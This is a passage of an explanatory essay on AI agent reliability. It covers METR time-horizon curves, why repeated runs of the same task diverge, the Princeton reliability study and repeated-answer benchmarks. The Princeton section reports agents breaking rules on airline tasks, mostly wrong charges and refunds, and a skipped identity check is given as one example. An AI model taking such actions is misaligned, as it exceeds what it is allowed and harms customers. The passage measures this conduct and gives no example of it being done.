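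Ord found it persuasive that k was below 1 for every model, by a statistically significant margin. A better fit alone would not have been enough, since adding an adjustable number to a curve always lets it fit at least as well.

Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of ten hours, or 600 minutes. Its horizon at another success rate s is 600 × (ln(s) / ln(0.5))^(1/k) minutes. For 80%, the ratio of the logarithms is 0.322. With a constant hazard rate (k = 1), the 80% horizon is therefore 600 × 0.322, or 193 minutes. With k = 0.6, we raise 0.322 to the power 1/0.6, which gives 0.151, so the 80% horizon is 91 minutes.

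| | Constant hazard rate (k = 1) | Weibull (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| 80% horizon | 193 minutes | 91 minutes |
| 90% horizon | 91 minutes | 26 minutes |
| 99% horizon | 8.7 minutes | 31 seconds |
| Success on 20-hour tasks | 25% | 35% |
| Success on 40-hour tasks | 6% | 20% |

If the 50% horizon stays the same, a falling hazard rate raises the success rate on tasks longer than the horizon and lowers it on shorter ones. The success rate at one hour is 84%, compared with 93% under a constant hazard rate. A person with the same ten-hour horizon and k = 0.37 would complete 31% of the 40-hour tasks.

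Newer models lowered the hazard rate by the same factor at every point in a task, while k hardly changed. That would explain why METR's 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar speeds. With a seven-month doubling time and k = 0.6, each extra nine of reliability (going from 99% to 99.9%, for example) takes about 39 months instead of the 23 it would take with k = 1, because the horizon has to grow 46-fold instead of tenfold.

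Two reasonable readings of the same data differ on whether Claude Opus 4.5 closed the gap with humans. The model had a long 50% horizon but an ordinary 80% horizon, so Ord expected its k to be close to the human value. Hamilton's estimate instead resembled those for other models, which Ord found puzzling and thought might be noise. In the discussion of *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, one participant concluded from the slope of METR's own curves that models had basically caught up with humans at Claude 4.5, but called the trend in slopes quite noisy.

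### What a falling hazard rate means

Sinha and colleagues found that models made more mistakes per step as a run went on, which seems to contradict Hamilton's analysis. However, they measured errors at individual steps, mostly in models that did not reason first, and gave no credit for recovering from a mistake. Hamilton's hazard rate comes from comparing METR's success rates on short and long tasks, which do not show when in a run an agent went wrong. That rate can fall even if no agent becomes less likely to fail as it works.

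If an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of its tasks and ten hours on the other half, its hazard rate is constant on each kind of task but appears to fall when the two are averaged. On average it fails 28% of one-hour tasks, so its hazard over the first hour appears to be 28%. Between ten and 11 hours, its average success rate drops by only 7%, because by then nearly all its successes are on the kind of task it is good at. Someone who saw only the averages would conclude that the agent's hazard rate had fallen by about three quarters. Ord explained the human curve the same way, but with a mix of people instead of a mix of tasks.

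METR's results for GPT-5 suggest that its success depends heavily on the particular task, not just on chance. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR now normally runs each task six times. If each run had been a coin toss, only about 3% of tasks would have had all successes or all failures over six runs.

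If agents become less likely to fail as they work, a team with a chained system is better off with one long run than several short ones. If agents are simply better suited to some tasks than others, the length of the run matters less than the choice of task, and the team should find out which tasks suit its agent. METR's averages can't separate these two explanations, but a team with traces of its own runs could check how often runs that were still on track after an hour went wrong in the next hour.

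### METR's figures and their uncertainty

METR's published horizons allow a rough check on both curves. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists METR's figures for GPT-5 and OpenAI's earlier o3, and Ord's first essay gives those for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. All the figures are in minutes of human working time.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Constant hazard rate predicts | Weibull (k = 0.6) predicts |
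|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 | 15 | 19 | 9 |
| o3 | 92 | 20 | 30 | 14 |
| GPT-5 | 137 | 25 | 44 | 21 |

METR's 80% horizon falls between the two predictions in each case and is closer to the Weibull for GPT-5. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because METR reads both horizons off one fitted curve. METR (2026) warns that the curve has too few parameters to fit its two ends separately. A model that gets better at very hard tasks can therefore have a shorter 80% horizon, even if it does no worse on easy ones.

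The estimated horizons depend heavily on the choice of curve. In a later analysis of its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) found that failures on very easy tasks tend to flatten the fitted curve, which lengthens the 50% horizon and shortens the 80% horizon. For recent models, reasonable alternatives cut the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. If both extremes applied to GPT-5, its 80% horizon would be more than half its 50% horizon. That ratio is higher than a constant hazard rate would give, so it would imply a k above 1. The two extremes may never occur together. However, the Weibull curve also has only two adjustable parameters, and stray failures on easy tasks could distort it in the same way. Hamilton's finding that k is below 1 is therefore less certain than its consistency across models suggests.

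The newer models have longer horizons, but the estimates are less precise. The confidence interval around Cotra's 12-hour figure for Claude Opus 4.6 extends to 66 hours, although none of METR's tasks takes a person more than 30 hours. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and noted that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

METR is also least certain about the lengths of the long tasks. When it expanded its suite in January 2026, it had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more, and estimated how long the rest take (METR, 2026). For the tasks it has timed, it averages only the successful attempts. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed human attempts raises models' horizons by 28% to 47%, and that including the uncertainty in human times widens the confidence intervals by 14%.

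All these figures describe one agent working alone on well-specified tasks that a program can score. The pump team therefore can't use a model's 12-hour horizon to work out how long a job its four agents can complete together.

### Why the 99% horizon is unknown

In the ten-hour example, the 99% horizon is 8.7 minutes with a constant hazard rate and 31 seconds with the Weibull, a 17-fold difference. With METR's log-logistic curve it would be about ten minutes, based on Ord's report that the Weibull's 99% horizon is a twentieth of the log-logistic's. The log-logistic fits METR's data slightly better, but Ord leans slightly towards the Weibull because it seemed more plausible before anyone looked at the data. He regards 99% horizons as very uncertain.

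The constant hazard rate and Weibull curves nearly agree in the middle, where agents succeed on some tasks and fail on others and where most of the information comes from, but they separate at the ends. For nine-minute tasks, the constant hazard rate predicts about one failure in a hundred and the Weibull predicts about five. Around a hundred different tasks of that length might be enough to tell the curves apart, but METR has only about 230 tasks, ranging from one second to more than 20 hours. Repeating the same few tasks would not help much because, as GPT-5's results show, an agent often passes a given task every time or fails it every time.

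Both curves also assume that success declines smoothly as tasks get longer. When Fithian dropped the assumption of a fixed relation between human time and difficulty for AI, the resulting horizons did better in tests of prediction, and difficulty hardly changed between two and 30 minutes. Over that range, the Weibull curve in the ten-hour example shows failures rising from 2% to 11%. If difficulty is flat there, an agent that does well on half-hour tasks may do hardly any better on two-minute ones, and its remaining failures must have some cause other than length.

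METR expects the 99% horizon to grow as fast as the others. It could be right under either curve, because a horizon's starting length doesn't determine how fast it grows. A team that needs 99% success would do better to measure the success rate on its own work. Showing 99% success with 95% confidence takes about 300 varied, independent jobs without a failure, a tenth of the number needed to show 99.9%.

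## Why the same agent gives different results on the same task

GPT-5 got mixed results on some of METR's tasks across runs that started with the same instructions. Some of this variation is deliberate, because the software picks words partly at random. The rest comes from rounding errors on the servers and from tools that return different results. The agent builds on its earlier steps, so a small early difference can change the rest of the run.

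### Random sampling

A language model gives every possible next token a score. The software converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. A setting called temperature controls how much chance matters. If token i has score z_i, its probability at temperature T is

exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives an example with four tokens that score 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The top token has a 45% chance of being chosen at a temperature of 2, 64% at 1 and 87% at 0.5. At temperature zero the formula would divide by zero, so most software takes the top token every time instead.

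A program generates the draws from a starting number, called a seed, so they are not truly random. Two copies of a model with the same seed and the same input will write the same text if they compute exactly the same probabilities, but on a shared server the probabilities often differ.

### Why temperature zero is not enough

Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. For example, a computer evaluates (0.1 + 10^20) - 10^20 as 0, because rounding removes the 0.1, but it evaluates 0.1 + (10^20 - 10^20) as 0.1. A model's scores come from a huge number of such additions.

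*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 blog post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, rejects the common explanation that results vary because graphics chips run many calculations at once and may finish them in a different order each time. In the post's test, the same multiplication on the same chip gave identical results 1,000 times in a row.

The main cause is batching. A server processes several users' requests together, in batches whose size depends on how busy it is. The software splits up its sums differently for different batch sizes, which changes the order of the additions. The same request can therefore produce slightly different token scores when the server is more or less busy. If two tokens are almost tied, this can change which one the model outputs, even at temperature zero.

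To measure the effect, the company sent Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the company used software that adds numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical.

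*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) notes that current frontier models may not accept a temperature setting, so some users can't set it to zero. Neither temperature nor a seed controls the agent's surroundings. A web page can change between runs, a database can update and a request can time out. In the pump chain, the researcher's search of the trade press might return an article on Tuesday that did not exist on Monday.

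### How a small difference grows

A different token may change only the wording of a chatbot's answer, but it can change an agent's next action. Hydari and Iqbal describe a customer service agent for which a few tokens determine whether it looks up an order or escalates the dispute to a person.

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how soon repeated runs of the same task diverge. They tested three downloadable coding models (Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview and Devstral-2) on 500 real software problems and checked each fix with automated tests. Each model worked in two different agent programs, at temperature zero and at its recommended temperature, and attempted every problem ten times in each combination of program and temperature, for a total of 60,000 runs.

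Two runs of the same task typically diverged within the first 1% of their text. For DeepSWE-preview in the simpler agent program, the median point of divergence was token 5 at a temperature of 1.0. Lowering the temperature to zero delayed it to token 56 but did not prevent the runs from diverging.

In one case, Qwen3-32B had to add a feature to Django, a program for building websites. Two runs at temperature zero were identical for the first 93 tokens. Then one continued "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other "Let me check the Django source code". The first run searched a single file, put the new code in the wrong place and failed. The second searched the whole directory, found the right place and succeeded.

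These differences also affected total scores. The best and worst of ten runs over the same 500 problems differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and setting the temperature to zero did not narrow this gap. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with typical variation, researchers need about nine runs per agent to detect a real two-point improvement and 36 to detect a one-point improvement.

### How much agents vary

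*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) removed one source of variation by using simulated tools that always gave the same output for the same input. Six models each attempted 19 office tasks, such as scheduling a meeting, ten times at a temperature of 1.0, for a total of 1,140 runs. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.3 70B, all from 2024 or 2025.

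The order in which an agent called its tools had an average similarity of 0.87 between runs, on a scale from 0 to 1. The details it gave the tools, such as dates and search terms, had a similarity of 0.69. Final messages matched word for word less than 5% of the time. When two runs differed, the first difference came in the first two steps 60% of the time.

When a model used tools in a highly consistent order across runs of a task, 90.2% of the runs were correct, compared with 61.2% otherwise. Consistency in the details of the tool calls did not predict success, and Yagubyan concludes that such differences are harmless. That is reasonable for differences like looking up "Alice" in one run and "alice" in another. However, the scoring checked only a few key details, and in research the choice of search terms can determine what an agent finds.

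Vague requests, such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow", reduced the similarity of the details from 0.72 to 0.52. Yagubyan advises developers to clarify requests before switching models, reasoning that vagueness had a larger effect. However, the paper compares the two effects in different units. In the same units, vagueness and the choice of model each account for roughly 8% of the variation in the details.

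### Variation as a warning sign

If an agent varies more on tasks it gets wrong, a team can use the variation to find likely failures without knowing the right answers. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, tested for this pattern on 200 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from more than one article. Agents could search for articles, open them and submit an answer, and a route is a distinct sequence of these actions. Four models answered each question ten times at a temperature of 0.7, for 8,000 runs in total.

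| Model | Correct | Average routes in ten runs | Correct with one or two routes | Correct with four or more | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 2.3 | 86.4% | 60.3% | 0.62 |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 2.4 | 85.9% | 53.1% | 0.69 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.7% | 4.2 | 82.3% | 64.7% | 0.71 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 3.2 | 86.5% | 41.2% | 0.78 |

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a warning sign separates failures from successes. Here, it is the chance that the agent varied more on a randomly chosen question it got wrong than on a randomly chosen question it got right. A useless warning sign scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1.

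Variation between runs is a modest warning sign of failure. When Mehta used it to flag questions Claude might fail, the flags caught 64% of Claude's failures, but only 24% of the flagged questions were failures. The models' stated confidence worked even less well. On 100 questions put to Claude, GPT-5 and Llama, it had an AUROC of 0.48 to 0.55, compared with 0.65 to 0.74 for variation.

Hard questions partly explain the link between variation and mistakes, because they cause both. When Mehta controlled for difficulty, the link remained strong for Gemini, was weak for GPT-5 and Llama, and disappeared for Claude.

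A team could have its agent answer only when three runs agree, and send the other questions to a person. This raised accuracy from 74–82% to 87–88% for Claude, GPT-5 and Llama, but it tripled the cost, and the agents answered only 54–62% of the questions. Gemini's accuracy rose by only about one point.

Agreement between runs cannot reveal a mistake that an agent makes every time. On 5.5% to 10% of the questions, each model took only one or two routes to a wrong answer. Such mistakes made up 61% of Claude's errors but only 25% of Llama's. If newer models follow Claude's pattern, variation will become a weaker warning sign as they improve. *DFAH-Bench* (2026) warns that an agent may repeat a decision because it overlooks the same fact each time. The pump chain's researcher could leave out the footnote in all ten runs, and a reader could mistake the matching reports for reliable ones.

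Mehta also checked how well a single run ranks the models by drawing one run per question for each of the four models, ranking them on those runs, and repeating this 10,000 times. In 29.3% of the repetitions, the ranking differed from the one based on all the runs. The top two models were 1.9 points apart and the bottom two 1.5 points, so most of these errors were probably swaps between models with close scores.

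Some newer models vary much less. *EvoWeb* (2026), a test of coding agents, ran its evaluation three times and found a standard deviation of 0.004 for Claude Fable 5. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 it was about 0.025, so the difference of 0.001 between their scores is too small to show which is better.

### Reworded requests and failing tools

An agent that always gives the same answer to the same text may still give a different answer when a user rephrases the request. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) tested this on 20 tasks, such as booking a flight or processing a return, and used a program to check the final bookings and orders.

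Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded in 155 of 160 runs (96.9%) with the original wording and 141 of 160 (88.1%) with reworded requests. GPT-4o's success rate fell from 95.0% to 88.8%. The reworded requests also included irrelevant details and corrections partway through, so phrasing alone may not explain the whole drop.

Gupta also made tools fail on purpose. Agents succeeded 98.75% of the time when the only faults were timeouts, and 93.75% when tools refused requests because the agent had sent too many. Gupta concludes that such rate limits do the most damage, but each figure covers only 80 runs, so the difference is between one failure and five. A simple agent recovered from 38 of 47 faults, and a more complex one that wrote reflections on its failures recovered from 35 of 52. The paper claims that single-run scores overestimate reliability by 20% to 40%, but its results show no gap that large.

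### The same answer by a different route

*Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) compares agents' decisions and tool calls across 2,957 runs on invented financial cases. Claude Sonnet 4 handled 50 data errors three times each. It made the same decision all three times on 84% of them, but called the same tools in the same order on only 26%. On three compliance cases, GPT-OSS 20B called the same tools in the same order every time, but its decisions on the same case differed between runs.

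An auditor may need to know the route an agent took as well as its decision. In a case with a negative trade price, Claude's recorded decision was "quarantine" in all three runs, but only the first run called the tool that escalates a case to a person. The recorded agreement may also be too high, because the software filled in "quarantine" whenever it could not read a decision, and the logs don't record when it did so. On the compliance cases, Claude's routes differed only in the order or number of calls, which is harmless when the lookups don't depend on each other.

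Measured agreement also depends on the number of runs. If an agent has a 90% chance of one decision and a 10% chance of another, three runs will all agree 73% of the time, but eight will all agree only 43%. Khatchadourian ran some models three times per case and others eight, so the agreement figures for the two groups are not directly comparable.

The route also affects cost because extra steps use more tokens. Mehta ran the same four models on 50 coding tasks, five times each. The number of steps typically varied by 18% of its average for Claude and 69% for Llama. A budget based on one Llama run could be far too low.

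If a handoff contains only the word "quarantine", how the first agent reached that answer makes no difference to the next agent. Differences in what the first agent read can affect the next agent's work if the handoff contains notes. Suppose the pump chain's researcher includes the footnote in three runs out of five. A perfectly consistent analyst could then report a 5% fall in sales three times and 10% growth twice.

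### When variation is useful

Because an agent's results vary between runs, repeated attempts can solve problems that a single attempt misses. In the more elaborate of Bjarnason and colleagues' two agent programs, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of problems on a single attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and only 15.5% in all five. If a test can identify a working fix, the extra attempts raise the share of problems solved by 18.5 percentage points.

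Some models also do better on average with random sampling. In the simpler program, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of problems at a temperature of 1.0 and 20.4% at zero. Devstral-2 showed no meaningful difference. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) argues more generally against making models deterministic. Its argument is strongest when a team can compare several attempts, and weaker for an agent that issues refunds, where the first decision takes effect immediately.

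### What reduces variation, and what it costs

Lowering the temperature is free and can make an agent more consistent on short tasks. In a small test by Mehta with 20 questions and five runs each, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro took the same route in all five runs of each question at temperature zero. GPT-5 averaged 1.4 routes per question and Llama averaged 2.3. Accuracy hardly changed. Bjarnason and colleagues' coding runs were far longer, which left many more chances for a near-tie to resolve differently.

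Removing the batching effect slows the server. In Thinking Machines Lab's test, 1,000 short answers took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a version for SGLang, a program for running models, and *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) puts its overhead at about 34%. The slowdown also affects other users on a shared server. *LLM-42* (2026) found that one request that needed exact repeatability could cut the output of the whole batch by 56%. It proposes a method that checks and redoes tokens only for the requests that need repeatability. Customers of a hosted model can use these methods only if the provider offers them. A team that runs its own model can get exact repeats by fixing the seed and handling one request at a time, but it loses the efficiency of batching.

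A team can keep tool results the same across runs by recording them and playing them back. Khatchadourian notes that a recording has no reply if the agent makes a new request, so the team needs a rule for that case. Recordings help find faults because an engineer can change one instruction and see what else changes. They don't help with live work, where the agent needs current data.

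## Whether reliability has stopped improving

Teams can make an existing agent more consistent by fixing seeds and replaying tool results. They could also wait for newer models, which may vary less. The main evidence on whether waiting helps is the Princeton study by Rabanser and colleagues. Its latest version covers 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026, from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

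Rabanser and colleagues describe an "industry-wide plateau" in reliability in the caption to their opening chart, but the main text reports "small improvements", which means reliability is still rising. On a plateau, newer models score no higher than older ones, even though the test leaves room for higher scores. If reliability only lags, it is improving more slowly than accuracy. Scores can also look flat because most models are already near the test's maximum, so it can't measure further gains. The pump team would gain nothing by waiting for the next model if reliability had plateaued, and a little if it lagged. If scores were already near the maximum, the team would need a harder test before it could decide whether to wait.

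### How the Princeton study scores reliability

Rabanser and colleagues used 165 tasks from the GAIA benchmark, in which an agent browses the web, handles files and reasons through several steps. They also used 26 of the 50 airline tasks from a second benchmark, τ-bench, and excluded the other 24 because other researchers had found errors in them, such as wrong answer keys.

Each agent attempted every task five times. In further runs, Rabanser and colleagues reworded each request five ways, gave tools a 20% chance of failing, and changed details such as date formats and tool names. They asked agents to rate their confidence after each task, and had a language model check the airline runs for broken rules, such as skipping an identity check. They calculated twelve metrics from the results.

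| Group | Metrics | Share of overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome; same kinds of action; same order of actions; same cost | One third |
| Robustness | Accuracy with failing tools, changed formats and reworded requests, relative to normal accuracy | One third |
| Predictability | Calibration; discrimination; Brier score | One third (Brier score only) |
| Safety | Share of tasks with no broken rule; severity of violations | None |

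The overall score excludes safety because an average could hide a rare disaster. Calibration is how closely an agent's stated confidence matches its success rate. Discrimination, measured with AUROC, is whether the agent states more confidence on tasks it gets right than on tasks it gets wrong. The Brier score combines the two. It is 1 minus the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, where a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0.

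Outcome consistency is calculated from p, the share of runs in which an agent succeeds at a task. Each task scores (2p − 1)², and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. Suppose again that Agent A always solves the same 75% of tasks, while Agent B solves every task 75% of the time. For A, p is either 1 or 0, so every task scores 1 and A's outcome consistency is 1.0. For B, every task scores (2 × 0.75 − 1)² = 0.25, so B's outcome consistency is 0.25.

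With only five runs per task, the formula gives scores that are too high on average, because a few runs can agree by luck. B would score about 0.40 instead of 0.25, and an agent that succeeded half the time on every task would score 0.2 instead of 0. An early version of the paper also had a mistake in this calculation, which the team corrected after four readers spotted it. Rabanser and colleagues reported outcome consistency of 30% to 75% in the blog post about an earlier, 14-model version, but the correction may have changed those figures.

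### What improved and what barely moved

| Measure | Change over 24 months of releases | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Noticeably better in recent models, especially Claude | Improvement |
| Broken rules (*τ-bench*) | Much rarer in the newest models | Improvement |
| Overall reliability, *τ-bench* | Moderate gains | Lag |
| Reworded requests | Modest gains in the newest models, with large differences between models | Lag |
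| Failing tools and changed formats | Most models score close to the maximum | Ceiling |
| Outcome consistency | Low, with no dependable improvement across both benchmarks | Close to a plateau |
| Discrimination | Generally better on *τ-bench*, but flat or worse on GAIA | Plateau on GAIA |
| Overall reliability, GAIA | Barely any gain | Close to a plateau |

"Plateau" therefore fairly describes the results on GAIA and for outcome consistency, but not the study's results as a whole. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that reliability improved more on *τ-bench* because its tasks are more structured, which leaves an agent fewer ways to go wrong. They add that benchmark difficulty or the way they ran the tests could also explain the difference.

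Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action on every run but in a different order, so Rabanser and colleagues think developers should work on more stable planning. Reasoning models were generally more reliable, although their reliability improved less than their accuracy. On the harder GAIA tasks, most models' costs became less predictable, and Gemini and many Claude models took many more actions.

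Wrong charges and refunds were still the most common violations in the newest models, so the safety results matter most for agents that handle money. Most violations had low or moderate severity.

Calibration and safety may have improved because developers trained for them. Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Key Findings*, a page on the team's dashboard, presents the gains as evidence that deliberate optimisation works, but the paper notes that outsiders can't confirm this because the companies don't disclose how they train their models. If the dashboard is right, outcome consistency may be flat only because no developer has trained for it, and it could rise quickly once one does.

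### Does the score understate progress?

Outcome consistency can fall when a model gets better. Suppose an old model always solves 40 of 100 tasks and always fails the other 60. Its successor always solves 60, solves another 20 half the time, and always fails the last 20.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 40% | 70% |
| pass^5 | 40% | 61% |
| Outcome consistency | 1.0 | 0.8 |

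The new model does at least as well on every task and solves 50% more tasks five times in a row. It still counts as less consistent because it sometimes succeeds at tasks that the old model never solved. On a hard benchmark such as GAIA, tasks that moved from "never" to "sometimes" could explain part of the lack of improvement in consistency. This inconsistency is still a problem for someone who needs to know in advance which tasks to hand over. Pass^5, which can rise while outcome consistency falls, is a better guide for someone who wants more of the work done correctly every time.

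The Brier score, by contrast, can overstate gains in reliability. An agent that always reports 100% confidence has a Brier score equal to its accuracy. If its accuracy rises from 60% to 80%, its Brier score rises from 0.6 to 0.8 and its overall reliability by almost seven points, although its confidence estimates are no more informative than before. The same arithmetic applies to calibration, so part of the improvement there may come from higher accuracy alone. Rabanser and colleagues say in their blog post that they designed the metrics so that accuracy gains would not automatically produce reliability gains, but these two metrics don't meet that aim for overconfident agents. The overall score rose only a little even with this help from accuracy, which makes the lag in reliability more striking.

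The weights used in the overall score also flatten its trend. Handling failing tools and changed formats makes up two ninths of the score, and most models have little room to improve on either. Outcome consistency counts for one ninth, while another two ninths depend on whether an agent repeats the same steps at the same cost, which an auditor would value but a customer might never notice.

Differences in sampling settings may also hide some progress in consistency. Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero where they could, but reasoning models don't offer that setting and ran on their defaults. Reasoning models are more common among the newer releases, so the newer half of the chart probably includes more random sampling than the older half. The effect may be small, because Bjarnason and colleagues found that temperature zero barely made agents more consistent on long coding tasks.

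Finally, the evidence is narrow. With 26 airline tasks, an agent that succeeds three times instead of five on a single task loses 3.7 points of outcome consistency. The team also ran each benchmark with only one agent program, the software that runs the loop and supplies the tools. They plan to test products such as Claude Code and Codex, which could behave quite differently.

A reviewer on PREreview, a site for public reviews of preprints, notes that developers improve reliability mainly through that program, by adding retries, fallbacks and points where a person steps in. The reviewer also asks whether some of the twelve metrics move together, in which case the overall score would count the same property twice, and points out that a prompt's wording can change an agent's stated confidence. The reviewer praises the study and recommends publishing it. The review covers the 14-model version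 and critiques the method, but it doesn't include any new analysis of the data.

### How the Princeton team could be wrong

In the blog post, Rabanser and colleagues give three reasons to doubt their conclusion. One is that their choice of metrics is partly subjective, although they settled the list before running any experiments so that their expectation of slow progress could not influence it.

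Another objection is that reliability might stop mattering once accuracy is high enough. They dismiss this for today's models, but high accuracy limits how inconsistent an agent can be well before accuracy reaches 100%. If an agent's average accuracy is a, its outcome consistency is at least (2a − 1)², and it equals that minimum when every task has the same success rate.

| Average accuracy | Lowest possible outcome consistency |
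|---|---|
| 75% | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.64 |
| 95% | 0.81 |
| 99% | 0.96 |

Two agents with 75% accuracy can therefore differ widely in consistency by this measure, but two agents with 99% accuracy will be almost equally consistent, so the objection is mostly right for them. The remaining concerns are the size of the 1% failure rate and the severity of each failure, which is why Rabanser and colleagues set the target at three to five nines. They add in the paper's appendix that high accuracy on a benchmark's own wording doesn't guarantee the same accuracy when users phrase their requests differently.

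The last reason is that reliability could be improving more slowly than accuracy but still quickly in absolute terms. Rabanser and colleagues calculate that if the trend in their 14-model data stayed linear, agents would reach 100% reliability in about three years. They don't think it will, because they expect each tenfold cut in unreliability to be as hard as the one before.

The two projections give very different dates. A straight line that reaches 100% in three years removes a third of today's shortfall each year. If the remaining shortfall instead shrank by a third each year, each tenfold reduction would take 5.7 years. Both paths look the same in the first year, so telling them apart will require results from several more years of models.

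### Easy questions, sixteen times in a row

Newer models answer simple questions accurately enough that researchers can test what happens near the top of the accuracy scale. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people can answer without special knowledge. The questions come in 136 families of four. In one family, each question shows a picture of coloured writing. The first asks for the colour of the second letter of every word, and another asks for the colours of all the vowels.

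Each model answered every question six times, in a single turn and without tools. The strictest score, family pass^4, is the chance that a model gets all four questions in a family right on four attempts each, which takes 16 correct answers. The most lenient score, family pass@4, requires one correct answer out of the 16.

The top five models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but their family pass^4, the share of 16-answer runs with no mistakes, averaged 86%. GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest, at 92.4%. A drop of this kind is largely expected because one mistake fails the whole run. If the errors had been spread randomly across questions, only about 60% of runs would have been free of mistakes. The actual share was much higher because the errors were concentrated on a few questions.

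The clearest case is GPT-6.2 Astra, which got 97.9% of questions right at least once in four attempts and 97.5% right all four times, so its results hardly varied. It failed about 2% of the questions nearly every time, and those questions were spread over about 8% of the families. Princeton's formula would give it almost perfect outcome consistency. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a small and fast model, got 83.6% right at least once but only 52.6% right all four times. On average across the 18 models, Kelly and colleagues trace about half of the shortfall in family pass^4 to questions that a model always failed and the rest to questions it sometimes failed.

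The "Family Reliability Gap" is family pass@4 minus family pass^4, and it ranges from 7.6 points for GPT-6.2 Astra to 80.1 for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The name is a little misleading, because a model that always solved three questions in a family and always failed the fourth would have a gap of 100 points on that family despite giving the same result every time. Family pass@4 is also between 98.5% and 100% for every model, which leaves almost no room to improve, while family pass^4 can still rise.

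We can compare successive versions of the same model to see whether reliability is rising. The run-to-run gap here is pass@4 minus pass^4 on the same question, which is near zero for a model that always passes or always fails.

| Model line | Wrong on a single try | Run-to-run gap (points) | Family pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Astra, 6 to 6.2 | 3.2% to 2.2% | 3.1 to 0.4 | 83.4% to 92.4% |
| GPT Sol, 5.6 to 6.2 | 12.8% to 2.7% | 9.6 to 2.6 | 54.2% to 86.9% |
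| GPT Terra, 5.6 to 6.1 | 18.4% to 5.3% | 16.2 to 4.8 | 39.0% to 76.4% |
| GPT Luna, 5.6 to 6 | 24.1% to 25.2% | 21.0 to 24.5 | 28.6% to 25.6% |
| Claude Fable, 5.1 to 5.2 | 14.3% to 6.6% | 9.2 to 3.8 | 49.7% to 73.7% |
| Claude Opus, 5 to 5.5 | 18.7% to 8.8% | 9.0 to 6.4 | 47.3% to 63.0% |
| Claude Sonnet, 5 to 5.5 | 33.4% to 8.3% | 19.1 to 5.3 | 32.9% to 67.6% |
| Gemini Flash, 3.6 to 3.8 | 16.2% to 12.9% | 15.1 to 10.2 | 44.7% to 56.8% |

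In seven of the eight lines, the newer version varied less between runs, and the drop in variation was usually about as large as the drop in errors, or larger. On these questions, reliability has not stopped improving and does not clearly lag behind accuracy.

The gains may be exaggerated because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of seven earlier models had got wrong. GPT-5.5 was one of the seven, so its family pass^4 of 51.7% makes later models look better than they should. None of the models in the table was among the seven, but the older ones may share weaknesses with close relatives that were. The Astra and Fable comparisons are safer because both versions of each came out after they had finished collecting questions. The Fable gain is also well outside the margin of error, while the Astra gain is closer to it.

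Misreading an image, for example by miscounting objects or misjudging a position, accounts for 73% of the remaining wrong answers. The nine best models had a family pass^4 of 83% to 97% on text questions and 64% to 89% on questions with images. The researcher agent would be more likely to get the pump company's revenue wrong if the annual report showed it only in a chart than if it gave a table.

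More reasoning helps much less with images than with text. When Gemini 4 Carbon switched from low to high reasoning effort, its family pass^4 rose by 42 points on mathematical and rule-following questions and by 3 points on vision questions. Some models gained almost nothing overall, so a team should test the higher setting on its own work before paying for it.

People aren't perfectly reliable on these questions either. Volunteers with only pen and paper correctly answered 90.8% of the families' first questions, and Kelly and colleagues had already removed families if fewer than three of four people solved the first question. Nobody answered the same question four times, so there is no human family pass^4 to compare with the models' scores.

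The Princeton study and *Humanity's First Exam* disagree about the trend, but they tested different models on different tasks. The Princeton study covers models released up to mid-2026, and most of those in *Humanity's First Exam* came out later. Consistency may have started to improve since then, or it may have been improving all along on short questions but not on long tasks with tools. Running the newest models through GAIA five times each would help settle which explanation is right. Kelly and colleagues list agent tasks among the extensions they want to see.

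### Success on real research tasks

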